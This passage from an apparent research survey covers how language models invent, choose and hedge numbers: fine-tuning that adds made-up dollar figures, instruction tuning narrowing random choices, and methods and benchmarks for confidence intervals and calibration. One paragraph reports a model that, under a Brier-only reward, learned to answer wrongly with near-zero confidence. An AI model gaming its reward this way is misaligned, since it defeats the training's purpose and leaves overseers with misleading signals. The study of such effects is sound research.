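The drop in the last column, from 17.9 to 3.8 percent, isn't an improvement. The detector had mostly flagged the original model for repeating statements that were in the source, such as that margins "remained stable". When the researchers checked a sample by hand, they found that the model's true rate was near zero. The other columns have errors too. Most of the original model's overt "inventions" were dollar amounts copied correctly from 10-Ks, and a check by two people suggested that the software missed almost half of the second and third kinds. (The paper also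 disagrees with itself in places. Its appendix counts 15 overt cases for the original model, which would be 6.3 percent, and its abstract gives 98 percent where the tables have 90.8.)

When summarizing the 120 texts without absolute figures, the original model invented a sum of money once. After training on financial writing, it did so in 96.7 percent of the summaries. For example, one text said only that a company's data center revenue had risen 142 percent. The original model repeated this correctly, but the fine-tuned one reported revenue of USD 1.3 billion, growth of 13 percent and operating cash flow of USD 1038 million.

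The case against numeracy training is weaker. The version trained on calculations was also trained on the finance questions, so the calculations may not account for the whole increase. On texts without absolute figures, it invented sums slightly less often than the version trained on writing alone (90.0 against 96.7 percent). The increase came from texts with such figures, where the rate rose from 69.2 to 91.7 percent. The version with 3,500 writing examples is also a poor comparison, because it often repeated one sentence over and over and so had less room to invent anything.

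Poor arithmetic doesn't explain the invented figures either. The original model got none of 50 financial calculations right to within 1 percent, yet it rarely made up a figure. A version trained only on calculations got 32 percent right by the same standard.

The models repeated the same figures across summaries. "USD 3.3 billion" appeared in 37 percent of the summaries from the model trained on 1,000 writing examples, and "USD 1011 million" in half of those from the model also trained on calculations. Li and Liu conclude that the models memorized standard figures and inserted them regardless of the text, though they didn't trace the figures to particular training examples.

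Another possible explanation is that the recurring sums come from the way Mistral generates numbers. Seven of the eight sums listed as recurring begin with 1, including 1011, 1033, 1038 and 1111 million. Mistral writes one digit at a time, and in this test it always chose the most probable token. A model that had learned only that a sum of money comes next would write the most likely first digit, then the most likely second digit, and so on, and small digits are the most likely when a model is unsure. It could produce 1011 repeatedly without ever having seen it. Searching the training data for "1011" would help decide between the two explanations.

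Either way, the models failed differently from Gemini, which had a true number to learn but wrote a different one. In these summaries there was often no number to recall, and fine-tuning had taught the models that a financial summary should contain one. Li and Liu didn't count invented names of companies, products or executives, so their results don't show that fine-tuning makes numbers easier to invent than names.

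### Favorite numbers after instruction tuning

Instruction tuning, which trains a model that continues text to follow requests, also changes which numbers the model picks when any number will do. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, compared 15 open models before and after instruction tuning. Developers often combine fine-tuning on example answers with preference training in this stage, and the comparison can't separate their effects.

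Ansari asked each model for a random whole number in a given range and calculated the probability of every answer. The distance from an even spread is

½ Σ |P(n) − 1/N|,

where N is the size of the range. It is 0 when all numbers are equally likely. For numbers from 1 to 30 it can reach 0.967, when the model always gives the same answer.

All 15 models chose less evenly after tuning. Google's Gemma 3 4B went from 0.135 to 0.966 and chose 17 more than 99.9 percent of the time. The smallest change was from 0.145 to 0.260. In Qwen3-4B, the model in which Huang and Liu switched an answer from 17 to 15, the probability of 17 rose from 7 to 98 percent with Ansari's wording. The probability of 17 rose in ten models and fell in five, so tuning didn't give the models a common favorite.

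The tuned models did all avoid round numbers. When choosing from 1 to 100, they almost never chose multiples of ten, while the original models chose them about as often as chance would predict. The original models already chose the lowest and highest numbers less often than the rest, and the tuned models almost never chose them.

No choice in this experiment could be false, so the results don't show that tuning damages knowledge. They do suggest a risk for facts a model doesn't know. If tuning narrows the model's guesses about populations as it narrowed its random choices, the model will repeat the same wrong figure, and a method that scores claims by how often an answer recurs will score that figure as if the model knew it. Tian and colleagues avoided some of this risk by drawing their repeated answers from the original Llama 1, which had no instruction tuning. An aversion to round numbers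 could also make a guess look precise, since readers are more likely to recognize "about 50,000" as an estimate than 47,300.

### Whether restraint carries over to numbers

Honesty training could plausibly help with numbers as much as with names. A model can learn to answer "I don't know" when asked for Popper's birth year without having stored the year. In a DPO pair that prefers "I don't know" to "1903", the answers differ from the first token, so the pair trains the model on whether to answer at all. The same response would also suit a question about a birthplace. Teaching this one general habit should be easier than teaching thousands of separate figures, and how a number splits into tokens would hardly matter.

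Two of the results above support this view. The biographies became more accurate for people outside the training data, which shows that a preference for accuracy can spread beyond the facts in the pairs. The original Mistral model added a sum of money to only one of 120 texts that had none, so a model that is bad at arithmetic can still avoid adding figures. But it did so by staying close to a text in the prompt, which is a different task from abstaining on a question about a fact that its weights may or may not store. Training on 1,000 examples of financial writing was also enough to eliminate this behavior.

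Some researchers suspect that fine-tuning damages honesty in general by rewarding a model for always answering. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this explains why models forget. Qwen 2.5 1.5B was fine-tuned on 8,000 facts it knew and 8,000 it didn't. As it learned the new facts, its accuracy on other facts it had known fell by about 15 points. New facts about invented places with realistic names caused much forgetting, while facts about places with names like "Loc_fcfb42" caused almost none, even when there were a million of them. A general habit of answering should cause similar damage whatever the new facts are about, so interference between similar names is a better explanation.

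That result concerns facts the model could once recall, so it doesn't show how a model behaves on facts it never learned. Kaplan and colleagues also found that penalizing the model for drifting from its earlier predictions during training partly remedied the problem. This cut the loss from 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. DPO uses a frozen copy of the model for a similar purpose. The same penalty might let a model learn financial style without becoming more prone to invent figures, but Li and Liu didn't try it.

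Even if the habit of admitting ignorance carries over fully, it could affect numbers and names differently. Suppose a model answers only when it is at least 50 percent sure. If it assigns a 20 percent probability to each year from 1900 to 1904 for a philosopher's birth, and a 60 percent probability to Vienna as the birthplace, it will name the city but withhold the year, even though it has narrowed the year to a five-year range. A model trained this way would make fewer false statements about numbers, but mostly because it would give fewer numbers. To distinguish this from better recall, researchers would have to count right, wrong and withheld answers separately for dates, other numbers and names.

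## Asking models for confidence intervals

A model that has narrowed a philosopher's birth to five possible years can give that range instead of guessing one year or saying nothing. Models aren't good at this yet. In a 2026 test that asked for ranges with a 90 percent chance of containing the true value, the best model's ranges contained it 79 percent of the time, and shortfalls in other tests have been much larger.

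### Three ways to report uncertainty

A model that isn't sure when a singer was born can state the probability that its exact answer is right, such as "1963, with 40 percent confidence". It can also give an interval that should contain the true year with a stated probability, such as "1961 to 1967, with 90 percent confidence". Or it can give a coarser answer, such as "the 1960s".

A model can attach a probability to any entity fact, and can be 40 percent sure of Vienna as easily as of 1963. But an interval requires answers that have an order, and names have none. A model could list Vienna, Graz and Linz, but it couldn't describe the list by its two ends. Some names have useful coarser answers, such as "Austria" for a birthplace. If the question is which record label signed a band, though, the obvious coarser answer is "a record label", which only repeats the question.

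A coarse date, such as a decade, is an interval, but the calendar fixes its endpoints, so using one can lose information. If the model has narrowed a person's birth to between 1958 and 1962, no decade contains all five years, and the model would have to answer "the twentieth century."

Researchers judge intervals by coverage, the share that contain the true value, and by sharpness, or how narrow they are. Coverage alone isn't enough, because a model could reach 100 percent by answering "between the years 1 and 3000" every time.

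### Why digit probabilities don't give an interval

A model assigns a probability to each digit it writes, but these probabilities don't directly give a confidence interval for the whole number. Suppose a model that writes one digit at a time has narrowed a count to the ten whole numbers from 195 to 204, all equally likely. It will start with 1 half the time and with 2 the other half, so the first digit is highly uncertain even though every candidate is within 3 percent of 200.

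If the model writes 199, its three digits have probabilities of 50, 100 and 20 percent, which multiply to a 10 percent probability that 199 is exactly right. This doesn't show where the other 90 percent lies. Suppose the model gives 195 to 199 the same probabilities as before but spreads the remaining 50 percent evenly over 200 to 299. The digits of 199 still have the same probabilities, but the narrowest interval that contains 90 percent of the total now runs from 195 to 279 instead of from 195 to 203.

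Computing the interval exactly requires following every sequence of tokens the model could generate and adding up the probabilities of the resulting numbers. Sampling many answers gives an approximation. Piskorz and colleagues avoided both by training their predictor to estimate intervals from the model's activations. For number series in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, its 90 percent intervals had coverage of 90 to 92 percent. However, the predictor estimates what the model would write, so it reproduces any error in the model's predictions.

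### FermiEval's questions and scoring

*LLMs are Overconfident*, by Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues at Stanford (2025), introduced FermiEval, the best-known test of stated confidence intervals. Its 1,000 questions come from Science Olympiad, an American school competition, and ask for rough estimates of the kind the physicist Enrico Fermi liked to make. One question is how many pounds of ants there are on Earth if all humans together weigh a trillion pounds. The answer is always a power of ten, in this case 10<sup>11</sup>.

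Epstein and colleagues set aside 500 questions for adjusting the intervals and tested on the other 500. They asked three small commercial models (GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a version of Grok) for intervals at 90, 95, 99 and 99.8 percent confidence. Each model could reason briefly but had to finish with two whole numbers, L and U, for an interval from 10<sup>L</sup> to 10<sup>U</sup>. On average, the 99 percent intervals contained the answer only 65 percent of the time.

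Some of the misses may come from errors in the answer key. One sample question asks how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania, and the key gives 10<sup>13</sup>. The state covers about 119,000 square kilometers and a penny is about 19 millimeters wide, so it would take more than 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> pennies, over 30 times the key's answer. A few such errors could keep any model with sensible intervals from reaching 99 percent, but they couldn't explain a shortfall of 34 points.

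To score coverage and sharpness together, the researchers used the Winkler interval score:

score = (U − L) + (2/α) × d.

The term α is the share of misses the stated confidence allows, which is 0.01 for a 99 percent interval. The term d is the distance from the true answer to the nearer end of the interval, or zero if the answer lies inside. Lower scores are better.

The true exponent for the ants is 11. An interval from 10<sup>12</sup> to 10<sup>13</sup> has a width of 1 and misses by 1, so at 99 percent confidence it scores 1 + 200 × 1 = 201. An interval from 10<sup>5</sup> to 10<sup>20</sup> contains the true value and scores its width, 15. At 90 percent confidence the penalty for a miss is smaller, so the first interval scores 21, while the second still scores 15.

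The score rewards a model for reporting the interval it actually believes. Moving one end of a 99 percent interval outward by one power of ten adds 1 to the width but takes 200 off the penalty whenever the answer lies beyond that end. The move therefore improves the expected score only if the model puts the chance of that above 1 in 200, which is the 0.5 percent that a 99 percent interval should leave out on each side.

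The table shows the results for GPT-4o-mini. The token method and the conformal adjustment are two attempts at repair.

| Stated confidence | Coverage, stated intervals | Coverage, token method | Score, stated intervals | Score, token method | Score, conformal adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% | 27.9 | 33.3 | 20.8 |
| 95% | 59% | 89% | 55.6 | 52.7 | 42.7 |
| 99% | 64% | 90% | 237.6 | 191.0 | 109.0 |

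GPT-4o-mini's 99 percent intervals contained the true value about as often as its 90 percent intervals. The small difference could be due to chance, which alone moves these rates by about 2 percentage points with 500 questions.

### Repairing the intervals

Conformal prediction corrects intervals by measuring how badly earlier ones missed. For each question with a known answer, Epstein and colleagues calculated how far the answer lay outside the model's interval, counting the distance as negative if the answer lay inside. They sorted these distances from smallest to largest and, for 99 percent confidence and 500 questions, picked the 496th, which is the fifth-largest. They then widened every new interval by that distance at both ends. If the new questions are like the old ones, at least 99 percent of the widened intervals should contain the answer, however poor the originals were.

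The adjustment brought coverage close to the stated levels for all three models. At the 99 percent level, it cut GPT-4o-mini's score by 54 percent, from 237.6 to 109.0, and the three-model average by 59 percent.

A score of 109 is still bad. If 1 percent of the intervals still miss, each power of ten in the average miss adds 2 points. For the average interval to span only ten powers of ten, the misses would have to be off by about 50 powers of ten on average. Unless a few very large errors account for most of the score, the repaired intervals span dozens of powers of ten. An interval from 10<sup>−10</sup> to 10<sup>40</sup> pounds of ants contains the true value but is too wide to be useful.

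The token method reads the probability the model assigns to each possible exponent and collects the most likely ones until their probabilities add up to the stated confidence. It doesn't need questions with known answers, and it brought coverage to between 85 and 90 percent. It worked because the format reduced each answer to a small whole number, which avoids the branching that occurs with longer answers, such as a company's total assets written out in full.

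Epstein and colleagues propose that a model makes its intervals too narrow because it neglects the tails of its probability distribution. They suggest that each time it answers, it uses only a randomly positioned slice of the possible values and treats that slice as the whole distribution. If the slice holds a share β of the total probability, an interval stated at 1 − α covers only β(1 − α). With β at 0.65, coverage would be 58.5, 61.8 and 64.4 percent at the three levels in the table, fairly close to the observed 63, 59 and 64.

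The theory leads to a remedy based on quantiles, which is to ask the model for the same 90 percent interval many times, then take the 5th percentile of the lower ends and the 95th percentile of the upper ends. The researchers prove that, if the theory is right, the result approaches the interval the model would give if it considered every value, whatever the size of the slice. They don't report trying it. They also describe sampling many plain answers and taking quantiles of those, with the sampling randomness tuned on questions with known answers, but they dropped this method because of its cost.

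The random slice is an assumption. A simpler possible explanation for flat coverage is that the model writes a range of customary width, whatever percentage the question mentions. Asking the same question repeatedly could distinguish the two. If the random-slice theory is right, the interval should move from one attempt to the next, whereas a customary range should stay in much the same place. Restoring the tails also recovers only the model's own distribution. If fine-tuning has left that distribution centered near 912 donors when there were 578, it may still give the true number very little weight.

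### Newer models

FermiEval's models are old and small, and its questions test estimation more than recall. More capable models do better, but their coverage still falls short of the stated confidence level. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked 11 models 1,000 questions about quantities that were still unknown when the models' training ended, such as the year's shortfall in the world's silver supply. The models could search an archive of older news. At 90 percent confidence, coverage was 79.1 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 76.4 for Grok 4, 75.3 for GPT-5.4 and 61.5 for DeepSeek v3.2, the lowest. Newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally did better than their predecessors.

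Three of these models also gave 80 and 95 percent confidence intervals. Unlike GPT-4o-mini's, their coverage rose with the requested confidence level, but it always fell short of that level. Leaving the percentage out of the request cut GPT-5.4's coverage to 68.2 percent.

Coverage was also lower for large values. Most models' intervals contained more than 80 percent of true values between 1 and 10, but less than 65 percent of those above 100,000. Qin and Andriushchenko interpret this as a weakness in handling scale, but large quantities may also be harder to forecast, and their comparison doesn't control for difficulty.

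In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) found much worse coverage on questions closer to recall. They asked models for 400 statistics about health, personality, jobs and pay, such as the share of Germans who are extremely conscientious. They calculated the answers from survey data, so a model was unlikely to have seen the exact figures. The models' 95 percent intervals contained the answer between 9 and 44 percent of the time, with Claude Opus 4.5 at 42.6 percent and GPT-5.2 at 20.0. More reasoning didn't raise coverage overall, though it helped Opus 4.5 considerably in Qin and Andriushchenko's forecasts. *OpenEstimate* (2025) found that models' estimates of real-world statistics were often no better than estimates from a handful of samples.

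Intervals can be wide and still have poor coverage. In *Algorithmic Blindness in Large Language Models* (2026), models predicted how well algorithms would perform. Their ranges were 8 to 27 times wider than the true ones, yet seven of the eight models had lower coverage than random ranges did. Those seven models' ranges were in the wrong place, and adjusting the models' confidence would not easily fix that.

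The best results come from giving a model the interval's width and asking for the probability that the interval contains the true value. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) gave models a person's sex and minimum age. They asked each model to estimate the age at death and give the probability that its estimate was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. They calculated the true probabilities from American life tables. For five reasoning models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, the stated probability averaged 53.5 percent, close to the true average of 54.2 percent. Six chat models were overconfident, with an average stated probability of 66.5 percent when the true figure was 52.8 percent.

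This shows that models can report uncertainty about a number quite accurately, at least when the spread of possible answers is public knowledge. But they were less accurate than the averages suggest on the hardest questions, which allowed only one year either way. On those, the models together stated 34.2 percent when the true figure was 9.6 percent.

### Answers of varying precision

When a model can't give an exact date, it can often still give the year. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, asked ChatGPT several times when the economist Mark Bils was born. It answered March 22, May 19 and August 15, all in 1958. The dates were wrong, but the year was right.

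The GRANOLA QA test accepts correct answers at several levels of detail and gives more credit for more specific ones. A method called DRAG, proposed alongside it, samples several answers and has a model state what they have in common. If the samples are different dates in 1958, for example, the final answer is "1958". With ordinary answers, accepting less specific ones raised accuracy by only about 5 points, because the models nearly always gave a specific answer. With DRAG, it raised accuracy by nearly 20 points.

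Although dates inspired the work, the answers in the dataset are entities. A question about a birthplace might accept Westcliff-on-Sea, Essex or England. Yona and colleagues also warn that coarse answers are easier to guess.

Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, trained models to choose how detailed an answer to give, and reported results for dates and places separately. They sampled 20 answers to each question about when and where well-known people were born or died. For dates, they trained the model to give the most precise answer that at least 16 of the 20 agreed on, whether a full date, a year or a decade. They trained it to say "I don't know" if the answers agreed on nothing.

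Their score gives 100 points for a correct full date, 54 for a correct year and 36 for a correct decade. Giving no answer scores 0, and a wrong answer at any level loses 100 points. The table gives the average scores. For comparison, the researchers shortened all the untrained model's dates to the same level of precision, usually the year, choosing whichever level scored best on the test.

| Model | Dates, untrained | Dates, cut to a fixed level | Dates, trained | Places, untrained | Places, trained |
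|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5 1.2B | −73.5 | 3.4 | 3.5 | −34.1 | 9.5 |
| Ministral 3 3B | −23.8 | 15.0 | 29.6 | −12.0 | 4.8 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 20.0 | 29.3 | 37.5 | −19.3 | 12.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −2.6 | 29.9 | 15.5 | 19.2 | 16.5 |

Training helped all four models with dates and three of them with places, and in three models the gain was larger for dates. So numbers don't seem to resist this kind of fine-tuning. But the training teaches a habit and adds no new facts, and the scales for dates and places aren't strictly comparable. For Gemma, deleting the day and month would have worked better than training.

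Neither study covers populations or sums of money. These have no standard levels of precision like day, year and decade, but a model could round them, answering "about 2 million" instead of 2,111,578, much as it might answer "the 1960s" instead of 1963.

### Confidence after reinforcement learning and editing

Some kinds of further training make models overconfident. In reinforcement learning, a model often tries answers and training reinforces the correct ones. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) points out that this encourages guessing, just as ordinary test scoring does. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), such training raised Qwen3-8B's average confidence from 88 to more than 98 percent and worsened its overconfidence.

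Changing the reward can help. In a method called RLCR, from *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), the model states a confidence q along with its answer and earns

c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard penalty for misplaced confidence. A confident right answer earns 1, a confident wrong one −1, and a wrong answer with zero confidence 0.

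The reward for correctness is essential. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) compares several rewards. In one set of results, rewarding only correctness gave 21 percent accuracy and an average confidence 49 points too high. A reward like RLCR's gave 19 percent accuracy and cut the excess confidence to 19 points. With the Brier penalty alone, accuracy fell to 0.1 percent, because the model learned to answer wrongly and report almost no confidence, which is almost perfectly calibrated. An interval score prevents this because the model can't choose the true value and is penalized for wide intervals.

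Knowledge editing seems to make models underconfident instead. Hasegawa, Sakai and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Editing Induces Underconfidence in Language Models*, compared models' token probabilities with their accuracy on reworded questions about the edited facts. The probabilities were usually too low relative to accuracy after editing with ROME or with IKE, which puts the new fact in the prompt. The researchers suggest that an edit succeeds once the new answer is much more probable than the alternatives, so nothing in the methods pushes its probability higher. Models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback tended to be overconfident, and editing partly offset this.

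Editing can also make a model's confidence less reliable on unedited facts. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, made 1,000 edits to Qwen2.5-7B, then tested it on other facts using passages that agreed or disagreed with its answers from memory. In the quarter of decisions where the model was most confident, the error rate rose from 21.7 to 34.2 percent. With one editing method, accuracy on a general multiple-choice test didn't change.

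None of these studies of training and editing tested numbers separately or had models give an interval. Anand mainly used CounterFact, which contains no numbers. So it remains unknown whether a model that has just received a new population figure would put a sensible range around it.

### Whether numbers need their own honesty test

A test of honesty usually checks whether a model's answers are right, whether it admits ignorance, and perhaps whether its stated confidence matches its accuracy. The argument that numbers need a test of their own has three premises:

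1. People who use a number often need to know how far off it might be. A planner can work with a population figure that is 5 percent too high, but not with one that is twice the true value.
2. The probability that the exact figure is right doesn't tell them. A model can give 199 a 10 percent chance whether the rest of its probability lies within ten units or within a hundred.
3. A model can report one kind of uncertainty well and the other badly.

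If all three hold, a model could pass every test of exact answers and still mislead people about the size of its errors.

The best evidence for the third premise comes from FermiEval. On the same questions, intervals based on GPT-4o-mini's token probabilities contained the true answer 85 to 90 percent of the time, while the intervals it wrote out did so only about 60 percent of the time. The contrast between the accurate life-expectancy estimates and the poor intervals for survey statistics also supports the premise, but those tests used different questions and models.

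The best objection is that a routine correction may be enough to fix the intervals, in which case it hardly matters how bad they were at first. Hobor and colleagues found that a conformal adjustment brought most of their models close to 95 percent coverage. They also improved on the FermiEval version by widening each interval in proportion to its original width, which preserves the model's estimates of which questions are hard.

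However, a developer needs numerical questions with known answers to calculate the correction, and collecting the model's intervals on them is already a separate evaluation. The guarantee also holds only on average over similar questions, so a correction fitted to questions about company accounts carries no guarantee for questions about populations.

Recalibration can also make confidence scores less useful by removing the differences between them. Wang, Deng and Yang (2026), in *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement*, had models rate texts on numerical scales and estimate the chance that each rating was close to the human one. Standard corrections cut the average calibration error from above 0.4 to below 0.03 in some cases, but often by giving every rating nearly the same confidence. Such scores are correct on average but don't help anyone decide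 which ratings to trust, so separate evaluation is still needed.

### Whether they need their own training

The stronger claim, that models need training aimed specifically at expressing numerical uncertainty accurately, depends on two further premises. The first is that capable models still give poor confidence intervals when they receive clear instructions. The 2026 results support this, although the intervals are improving. The second is that more general training won't fix the problem.

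One reason to expect that it won't is that RLCR's reward checks only whether the answer is right, so, like preference training, it ignores how far off a wrong number is. Some newer rewards account for distance. *GPU Forecasters* (2026) trained a model to predict which of eight ranges a program's speedup would fall into, and one of its rewards penalizes probability placed one range from the correct one less than probability placed several ranges away. *From Critic to Confidence* (2026) rewards numerical predictions according to how close they are to the correct value, and uses the model's estimate of the reward it will receive as a measure of confidence. Qin and Andriushchenko suggest using an interval score as the reward, but haven't tried it.

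However, general calibration training may transfer. A model trained to detect its uncertainty about a name might use the same signal to widen an interval. In Ellinger and Groh's experiments, all four models gave coarser answers more often when the original model had been less confident, even on kinds of question that weren't in the training data. *Beyond Binary Rewards* also reports better calibration on unfamiliar kinds of question, though the remaining error was often high. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes training that improved calibration whether models stated their confidence as a fine or coarse probability, a score from 0 to 9, or a word such as "high".

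All four of those formats describe confidence in a single answer. An interval also requires the model to estimate how likely other values are, and nobody appears to have tested whether general training teaches this. The forecasting system *LEAP* (2026) takes only an estimate from the model and sets the uncertainty by fixed rules based on the kind of evidence. In a narrow application with plenty of past answers, such rules or a conformal adjustment may make special training unnecessary.

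It is still unclear whether models need separate training to give confidence intervals for numbers, but an existing design could help settle the question. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) trained one model to state its confidence in a single answer, another to say which of two answers was more likely to be right, and a third to do both. Researchers could replace the second task with giving intervals for numbers and limit the first to questions about names. Separate training would be unnecessary if the model trained only on names gave 90 percent intervals that covered about 90 percent of true values and were about as narrow as those from the model trained on intervals.
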